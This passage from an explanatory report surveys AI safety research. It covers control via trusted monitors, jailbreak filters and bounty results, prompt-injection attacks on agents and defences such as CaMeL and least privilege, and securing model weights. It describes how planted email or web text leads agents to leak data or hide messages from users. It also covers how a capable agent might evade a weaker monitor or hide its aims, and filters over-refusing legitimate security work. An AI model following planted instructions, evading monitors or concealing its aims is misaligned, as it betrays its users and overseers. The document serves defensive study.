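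Supporters of practical work reply that some of it does not assume the model has good aims. "Control" research looks for ways to prevent a model from doing damage even if it tries to, for instance by having a weaker, trusted model check its actions. Control mechanisms for untrusted models came 15th in the 2025 survey. Restricting what the accounting agent can change, and keeping a copy of the records where it cannot reach them, would limit the damage whatever its aims were. It is unclear how long such measures would work, because an agent far more capable than its monitor might find harmful actions that the monitor would not flag.

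The survey is of only limited help here. Theoretical work on how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of ranked 59th, but the survey's two-year horizon inherently disadvantages such research, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge for long-term work in general. Experts also disagree about theory more than its average scores show. Twelve people rated the importance of building AI systems whose safety can be proved, and some thought such systems vital while others thought them close to irrelevant. Their average rating was 3.92 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. This was the most divisive area in the survey when importance and tractability were considered together.

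Much of this dispute is about whether there will be time to fix problems after they appear. If AI systems become more capable gradually, and their failures stay small enough to learn from, what developers learn from securing today's agents should carry over to later ones. But if abilities jump, or if a capable system can hide its aims until it is too late to correct it, research that takes ten years has to start long before anyone can show that it is needed.

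## Defending a model against jailbreaks

Defences against jailbreaks ranked low in the 2025 expert survey. Around the same time, the AI company Anthropic was testing filters called Constitutional Classifiers on its Claude models. Hundreds of people have since tried to break the filters. Anthropic has published how long it took to break them, how much computing power the filters used and how many ordinary requests they blocked. These results give a fairly good idea of what progress on this problem looks like.

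### Robustness as a worst case

Researchers often write robustness as a contest between a designer and an attacker:

min_θ E[max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here *x* is an input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and *y* is the correct answer, "stop sign". The model *f* has weights θ. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, chosen from a set of allowed changes to make the loss as large as possible. E is the average of these worst-case losses over the inputs the model will receive. The designer chooses the weights that make this average as small as possible.

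Suppose model A has an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered photographs and 5 on photographs altered by an attacker, while model B has 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training favours A because it leaves out the max. The formula favours B, although B does slightly worse on unaltered photographs.

Nobody can compute the exact worst change for a large network, because there are too many candidates, so adversarial training searches for an approximate one. For each training photograph, the algorithm works out how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, then nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the loss. It repeats this several times, staying inside the allowed set, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer on the altered photograph. With ten nudges per photograph, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. An attacker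 with a better search method may still find a harmful change that training missed.

For images, the set of allowed changes is easy to define. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, and a designer can require that no pixel change by more than 8. A person would barely notice such a change, so the correct answer stays the same, and a computer can check the limit instantly.

Language has no such limit. Adding the word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while translating the sentence into French changes nearly every word and keeps the meaning. An algorithm also cannot change a word very slightly, as it can the brightness of a pixel. And a jailbreaker does not have to stay close to any original text, because any input will do if the reply contains the forbidden information. The jailbreaker can therefore use almost anything a person could type.

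Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the narrower goal of stopping universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. In the formula, the attacker picks a new δ for every input, whereas a universal jailbreak uses the same strategy throughout. The quantity to keep small is therefore max_δ E[L], which is never larger than E[max_δ L]. For example, if ten questions each give way only to a different trick, an attacker with all ten tricks gets ten answers, but no single trick gets more than one. Sharma and colleagues argue that the narrower goal covers most of the danger from novices, who would need help with many steps of making a weapon and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

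### From written rules to filters

The system begins with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules on what the filters should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and common medications. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example that the rules permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. The permitted list is essential because it keeps the filters from treating harmless chemistry as dangerous.

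A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes questions and answers for every category on both lists. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another automated process invents new attacks. This is roughly adversarial training for language. The developers can't calculate the worst input, so they generate many bad ones and train the filters on them. The filters may still be weak against attacks unlike any in the training examples, but when a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new examples.

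Anthropic uses the examples to train two classifiers, models that sort text into harmful and harmless. The input filter checks the user's request. The output filter checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token (a word or piece of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore read a harmless answer as it appears, without waiting for a final check.

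Training the output filter takes a loss that covers every position in the answer:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | first T′ tokens)), summed over T′ = 1, …, T

*y* is 1 if the whole answer of *T* tokens is harmful and 0 otherwise. *p* is the filter's estimate, after the first *T′* tokens, of the probability that *y* is 1. L_BCE is a penalty that grows as *p* gets further from *y*. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, which keeps the filter from drifting too far from a normal language model, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty.

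### Paying people to break it

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people from 800 applications, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

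None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions. When answers also had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, the best report answered five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. One report had looked like a complete success, but the output filter had raised an alarm, and an error in the software around it had then let up to 128 tokens through.

This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for any company to accept. Sharma and colleagues then built a lighter version for chemical weapons, with more examples of permitted content and a smaller model as the filter. Automated jailbreak attempts, including kinds absent from its training data, succeeded 86% of the time against ordinary refusal training and 4.4% of the time against the filters. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage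 points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filters also increased computing needs by 23.7%.

People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, but the low refusal rate comes from a different version, which the study tested only with automated attacks.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried. The 339 who got past at least one question spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four participants got past all eight, all in the last two days, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. It judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

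Anthropic says its challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who kept setting them off and fix a weakness. Both points are fair, but a real attacker would also have more than a week.

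### Why attackers should know the defence

Anthropic described the prototype's design to the people it paid to break it. Cryptographers have similarly held since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. An attacker can learn a lot about a secret filter by sending it requests and noting which ones it blocks. A test with a fixed list of old attacks leaves out this probing, and it makes any defence trained on similar attacks look stronger than it is.

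Two later studies show how large the difference can be. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two recent Claude models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies. Cisco compared single messages with longer, iterative attacks on 15 models. The iterative attacks raised the success rate from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, though three Amazon models resisted them better than single messages. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, so either test alone would have been misleading.

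### The 2026 redesign

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's own 2025 design, which used one filter to check the question and another to check the answer. They found that the filters could miss an exchange that was harmful as a whole if neither half looked harmful alone. Attacks of this kind tended to make the model less competent. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. This loss provides some protection, but the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce competence less.

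The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each answer together with the question. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair of filters. To save money, a cheaper filter screened all traffic first and passed only about a tenth of it to the exchange classifier. Because the cheaper filter refuses nothing by itself, it can be set to flag more than necessary.

A linear probe reduced computation the most. It estimates whether an exchange is harmful by taking a weighted sum of some of the millions of internal numbers that Claude already computes as it writes. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate model takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

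The probe also needed a different training loss. If a harmless answer and a harmful one both open with the same paragraph about wearing gloves, a loss that counts every token equally pushes the probe's estimate for that paragraph towards 50%, even though the paragraph is harmless. The new loss multiplies the penalty at each token by a weight proportional to exp(z/τ), where *z* is the probe's score for harm, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ was set to 1. A token with a score of −4 then counts about 1,100 times less than one with a score of 3. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty and give high scores only to the harmful passage.

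In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The errors of the probe and the classifier overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone. This result is an example of the benefit that Dung and Mai expected from safeguards with different weaknesses.

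Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack each design. They counted a break as high-risk if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| Design | Filter cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk breaks | Red-teaming queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
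| Cheap filter, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell, and robustness probably improved, but the evidence for the improvement rests on very few breaks. The oldest design's break rate would have produced an average of 3.7 breaks in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of one or none if breaks occur independently. The rounds also tested different guarded models and used partly different questions and rewards.

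Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk break, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. This result calls for caution because the bounty programme for the two-stage design without the probe also found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What a refusal costs

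A developer can make any filter stricter by lowering its threshold, but it then blocks more harmless requests as well as more attacks. On a service with a million requests a day, the 2025 prototype would refuse 440,000, the lighter version would add 3,800 refusals, and the 2026 system would refuse 500. Suppose that 100 of the million requests are attempts to build a weapon. Even if the 2026 system caught all of them, 400 of its 500 refusals would be of harmless requests.

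Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier study's 0.38%, but when they rebuilt the old design and measured it themselves, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from something other than the new design.

Refusals block more legitimate work in some subjects than in others. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent in quantity, but security professionals break into computer systems every day with the owner's permission. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked much of this work, including penetration testing, in which a firm hires someone to attack its network. Anthropic explained that legitimate and harmful requests of this kind differ only in context, and that it expected to keep blocking them until it could limit access to people it knew to be trustworthy.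 It also acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

Some newer tests count both the harmful requests a model answers and the harmless ones it refuses. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index of this kind. A developer should not be able to top such an index simply by making its model refuse more.

### Measuring the effort it takes

Pass-or-fail tests of safeguards can hide improvement, because nearly every system fails them. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested. But between two leading systems released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, about a fortyfold increase.

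The effort needed to find a jailbreak also connects a test to a threat model. An attack that takes an expert seven hours to develop will put off a curious teenager, who as a novice would need far longer, but it is little work for a foreign intelligence service. A longer search also gives the developer more chances to notice a user who keeps setting off the filters.

The Institute's figures for how long it takes to jailbreak a model vary widely. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of its red team, gives about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for some other harmful requests. Between companies, the time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. In the most recent case, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is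 close to the seven hours of 2025, but the earlier figure was for biology, so the comparison doesn't show whether either defence has become stronger.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if it exists, would cost more than $14,000. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, finding one cost under $300 each, and getting past Grok's hacking safeguards cost $24. These estimates assume an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. It therefore describes the result as a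 minimum standard for models, not as proof of security.

A success rate per attempt is harder to interpret, and less informative, than the time or money an attacker spends before the first success. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a 1.4% chance that one attempt breaks the chemical-weapons safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra would have about an even chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, since a method that fails once may fail every time, and the developer may ban the account.

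Measures of effort can also mislead, because a jailbreak that may take seven hours to find takes a minute to copy. The Institute's 10-minute result was so low because its expert used a method that was already public. Automation can reduce the effort too. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Some companies now want to grade jailbreaks. Anthropic has proposed a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4 for jailbreaks that help with hacking. SecurityBrief UK reported that the scale considers how much ability an attacker gains and how broadly. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum's rating also covers how easy a jailbreak is to use, and that it resembles the scores security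 engineers already give to software flaws.

### Are the defenders catching up?

The evidence for improvement is strongest where companies have spent the most. The Institute credits extra layers of safeguards, including Anthropic's filters, for the progress in preventing biological misuse. Greater capability alone did not make models safer. In data from a 2025 red-teaming competition for AI agents, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). FAR.AI also found that every weakness in the easily broken models belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. On this view, jailbreaks are largely a problem of underinvestment, and a company willing to spend enough on defences can make its models difficult to jailbreak.

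Sceptics can point out that no defence has held once enough skilled people attacked it. Cunningham and colleagues themselves write that no defence is perfectly robust and that adversaries typically find ways around defences that once worked. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 Singapore Consensus that developers are distributing models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities behind safeguards that people can consistently circumvent.

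Both sides can cite Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the UK Institute and others attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* describes what happened after the model came out on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that allowed searches for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic had added a new classifier, and users regained access the next day.

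Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help than other public models did. That is consistent with the earlier tests, because a search for universal jailbreaks can miss a narrow one. Whether a narrow jailbreak matters depends on the harm. Someone making a chemical weapon needs help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works on one question helps them little. In hacking, a single ability such as finding flaws in software may be enough. The goal Sharma and colleagues chose in 2025 therefore suits weapons better than hacking.

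Anthropic reported that the new classifier used in the repair also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that users whose requests it blocks get an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead.

The two views are compatible if robustness means making jailbreaks harder rather than impossible. The best filters have increased the expert work needed for a jailbreak from minutes to hours. They probably stop most novices, but they have not stopped experts with time and automated tools, and nothing in the published results suggests that they soon will. An attacker can also use a less protected model, or an open-weight one whose safeguards anyone can remove. For this reason, the UK Institute presents strong safeguards mainly as a way to give governments and companies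 time to prepare.

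## Protecting AI agents from instructions hidden in what they read

In a prompt injection, the attacker is whoever wrote the email, web page or document that the user's agent is reading, whereas in a jailbreak the attacker is the user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. If that email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the assistant may follow it.

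In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traces the problem to the way a language model receives the owner's request and the email as one sequence of tokens. A developer can label where the email begins, but the label is just more text, and the model follows it only as far as training has taught it to. Nothing in the network stops a sentence in the email from having the same effect as a sentence from the owner. Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because the flaw resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. Database programmers can dependably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but nobody knows a reliable way to do the same inside a language model.

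This danger has already appeared in a commercial product and on websites. A 2026 survey of agents by Qi and colleagues cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. A specially written email could expose private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. In July 2026, Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

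### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes what was then the largest public attempt to break AI agents. For a month in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 frontier models, competing for prizes totalling $171,800. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a harmful goal for the attacker. In one, an assistant in a medical setting had to avoid showing one patient's records to another. Participants could attack in the chat or plant text in material the agent would read. An automated judge scored each submission, and human experts handled appeals.

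Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them succeeded, or about 3.4%. Every model broke at least once on every target behaviour. Planted text worked far more often than direct attacks:

| What the attacker was after | Direct attack in the chat | Text planted in what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
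| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All attacks | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions rather than attempts, which is probably why these rates are higher than 3.4%. Participants also chose their own methods and targets, so part of the gap between the columns may come from which participants used planted text and against which targets. But the gap is large, and planted text worked best for leaks and forbidden actions, the two goals that matter most for an assistant with access to an inbox.

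Zou and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but this did not hold consistently between individual models. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on tests of ability, without a matching gain in robustness. Longer reasoning before answering made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini. Attacks that broke the most robust models also tended to work on less robust ones, so a company that switches models may keep the same weakness.

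*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, which covered only attacks through planted text. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also concealed what had happened. In one such scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary summary, so the user misses the deadline.

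Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The contest favoured attackers, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks confined to a single turn. The correlation between a model's score on hard science questions and its vulnerability was weak (r = −0.31) and, with only 13 models, not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on those questions, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini as against Kimi. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than the model's general ability.

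### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Developers can use a form of adversarial training to teach the model to treat text from a web page or an email as information and never as an order. They often add a filter that checks text for planted instructions before the model reads it. Both measures leave the email assistant with all its tools. They cause problems mostly when a filter deletes harmless text, or when the owner wants the assistant to follow the instructions in a message.

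Willison objects that such defences stop most attacks but not all, and an attacker can keep trying. He points out that in web security, a defence against SQL injection that failed one time in a hundred would be useless.

Tests with a fixed list of attacks overstate how well these defences work, as they do for defences against jailbreaks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models, first with a fixed list of attacks and then with attacks that an automated program adjusted after seeing which ones succeeded. A filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adjusted attacks got through. Five defences kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero on that agent, but only one of them, Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, remained effective against the adjusted attacks. Ma and colleagues conclude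 that most existing defences are either insecure or make agents much less useful.

They also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request handed over the decision about what to do ("do whatever Bob's email asks") than when it spelled everything out ("remind Bob at this address about the 3 p.m. meeting") or left a detail for the assistant to look up ("find Bob's address in my last email and remind him"). A request that hands over the decision requires the assistant to follow instructions in the email, so training it to ignore such instructions would prevent it from doing what the user asked.

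### CaMeL, a defence by design

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does not try to recognise planted instructions. It arranges the system so that text from outside cannot choose what the agent does. The design extends Willison's own proposal from 2023 to split an agent into two models. For the reminder to Bob, it works like this:

1. A planner model receives the owner's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, has a second model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
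2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and fetches the email. The planner never sees the email.
3. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter keeps tags, called capabilities, on every value in the program. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Bob's address came from the email, so it inherits the email's "untrusted" tag.
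5. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks the tags against a security policy. If the owner already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the owner to approve it.

A planted instruction to forward the inbox fails because the program contains no step that forwards anything, and the quarantined model cannot add one. A subtler attack leaves the program unchanged but gets the quarantined model to return a stranger's address as Bob's. Willison's 2023 design would have sent the reminder to the stranger. In CaMeL, the policy check in the fifth step catches this attack.

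*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59. With attacks present, CaMeL completed 195 of 629 tasks and SecureClaw completed 356. The tests used adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent, and a rival has little incentive to get the best out of either. Still, the adaptation alone is unlikely to explain a twofold difference, and Progent was adapted too.

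Much of the difficulty comes from the first step. An ordinary agent reads the email, finds that Bob has moved to a new firm and looks him up in the address book. CaMeL's planner has to allow for that possibility before the email is opened. A request like "do whatever Bob's email asks" is harder still, because the steps to plan are in the email, which the planner must not see.

The policies also burden the owner. Somebody has to write them and keep them up to date, and an owner who gets an approval request for every unfamiliar address will soon approve them all without looking. Willison, who has worked on software security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through himself.

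#### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies one tool at a time, as the program runs. An assistant might therefore spend an hour summarising a hundred emails and then fail at the last step because the policy forbids sending the result. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check before the program starts. Software turns the program into a map of every path it could take and tests the map against rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A rule for the email assistant could read:

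AG(send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)

"A" means on all paths and "G" means at every point, so the rule is that the program never sends an email unless the recipient is trusted. If some path breaks the rule, the software shows that path to the planner, which tries to repair the program. This saves wasted work and allows rules about whole tasks, such as "if you open a ticket, you must close it later". But the map includes some paths that could never occur, so the check may reject a safe program.

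#### When agents pass messages to each other

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. Suppose the owner's assistant reads the email and then hands the reminder to a second agent that handles all outgoing messages. The second agent treats the assistant as its user, so it accepts everything in the handover as a trusted request, including any text that came from the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of three such agents, each protected by CaMeL without extra policies. A planted instruction passed through two of them harmlessly and took effect in the third, which sent job applicants' details to an outside address.

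Their remedy gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving planner never reads. On a set of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately and 0.0% with the two channels. The 0.2% is an average over attacks that mostly did not target the gap between agents, so it may understate the risk from an attacker who knows about the gap and targets it. The extra protection again made the agents less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models, which write better plans.

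#### When the agent looks at a screen

Some agents use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to these agents by having the planner write a plan with a branch for everything it might find. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of the steps never ran. With this protection, the best models kept up to 57% of their normal performance.

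Planted text still could not add new steps, but false information on the screen could make the agent take a branch that the plan already contained. Policies are not much help here because a click at the same point on the screen might close a window or open a malicious website. A rule works better for an action such as sending an email to a particular address, which means the same thing every time.

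### Least privilege

Some protection is available without rebuilding the agent. Least privilege, an old principle in computer security, means that a program has only the access it needs. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes it the first of its ten principles for agents and adds that an agent's permissions should match its current task, whereas an employee's might stay the same for years. While the email assistant is looking for Bob's address, it needs to read one message but not send any. To deliver the reminder, it needs permission to write to Bob once. Anything further, such as forwarding the inbox, should require the owner's explicit approval.

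The companion report divides the work among several parties. The agent's developer ties permissions to the task and has software check each tool before the agent uses it. The company that deploys the agent decides which actions need fresh approval. The cloud provider supplies a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict both. An agent with network access can send the inbox to a stranger even if it cannot touch system files, and an agent with free access to system files may be able to give itself network access. OpenAI's coding agent Codex starts with network access off and can edit files only in the folder it is working in.

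These measures work only if people use them. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can run directly on its owner's computer with all the owner's permissions, so an attacker who hijacks the agent gains control of the machine. Huawei Cloud warns customers not to grant permissions with a single click just to save time. Guidance from Singapore, the United States and China supports least privilege, but the companion report notes that it is not yet an enforceable rule. Agents also need a common way to state and check permissions, especially when one agent delegates work to another. Permission frameworks, which the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked highly, aim to provide one. Alibaba, Cisco and Okta have jointly proposed a framework that covers chains of delegation.

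Progent is one way to automate the principle. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a language model reads the owner's request and lists the permissions the task requires, and software then holds the agent to that list. The agent can still read each result before choosing its next step, which helps explain why Progent completed twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL in the SecureClaw comparison. Progent was also less secure than CaMeL, and at least 20 of 629 attacks on it succeeded. Permission to write to Bob does not guarantee that the agent will send the message the owner wanted. If the request is vague, the list of permissions has to be broad or the agent will get stuck.

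Unlike training against planted text, least privilege also helps when an agent exceeds its authority with no attacker involved.

### Deployed agents in 2026

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of its own agents. According to VentureBeat, the system card (a report on a model's tests) it released in February 2026 gives results for an agent that works through a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. That about a fifth of attacks failed after 200 attempts even without the safeguards suggests that the agent resists attacks well in some situations and poorly in others, so an average success rate is a poor guide to the risk in any particular use.

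Results for a later model, Claude Opus 5, are much better. Anthropic reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios, and that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of planted instructions.

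This is real progress, and it avoids the loss of usefulness that CaMeL imposes. But zero failures in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar ones. The browser result also applies to Anthropic's own software, which has its own safeguards, so a company that builds an email assistant on the same model may not get the same protection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In June 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quoted Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, calling it an "unresolved problem".

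Dziemian and colleagues therefore want developers to combine training with limits on what an agent can do. In the email assistant's case, training the model well makes successful attacks rare, and the assistant's permissions determine how much damage they can do. If hidden instructions fool an assistant that can write to anyone, it will send the contents of the inbox to the stranger, but if it must ask its owner before writing to a stranger, the attack will probably end with an odd request for approval.

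## Protecting model weights

A company can filter what its model reads and writes, ban abusive users and restrict its agents, but these safeguards run on the company's own computers. A thief who copies the weights and runs them elsewhere avoids them all. The copy keeps its refusal training, which is part of the weights, but Gekker and colleagues point out that a thief can remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on relatively few examples, and that the model keeps its full abilities. A developer who notices a jailbreak can repair the weakness it exploits, but cannot restore refusals to a stolen copy, which the thief can pass on to anyone.

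Stealing a model's weights also spares the thief the cost of training, which is most of the expense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

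### RAND's five security levels

The scale that developers and their critics now use comes from the same RAND report. Sella Nevo and the other researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password cracking, bribery of staff and armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. Each security level describes what it would take to stop one class of attacker and includes everything required at the levels below it.

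| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, a log of who opens them, a second login step for sensitive accounts |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, a watch on every copy, break-in tests by an outside firm |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them, two people to approve sensitive changes |
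| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Separate servers with hardware limits on outgoing data, about 100 security staff |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world or special sealed hardware, armed guards, nobody alone with the system |

The last two levels differ in how much effort the attacker makes. The leading states can mount more than a hundred standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones.

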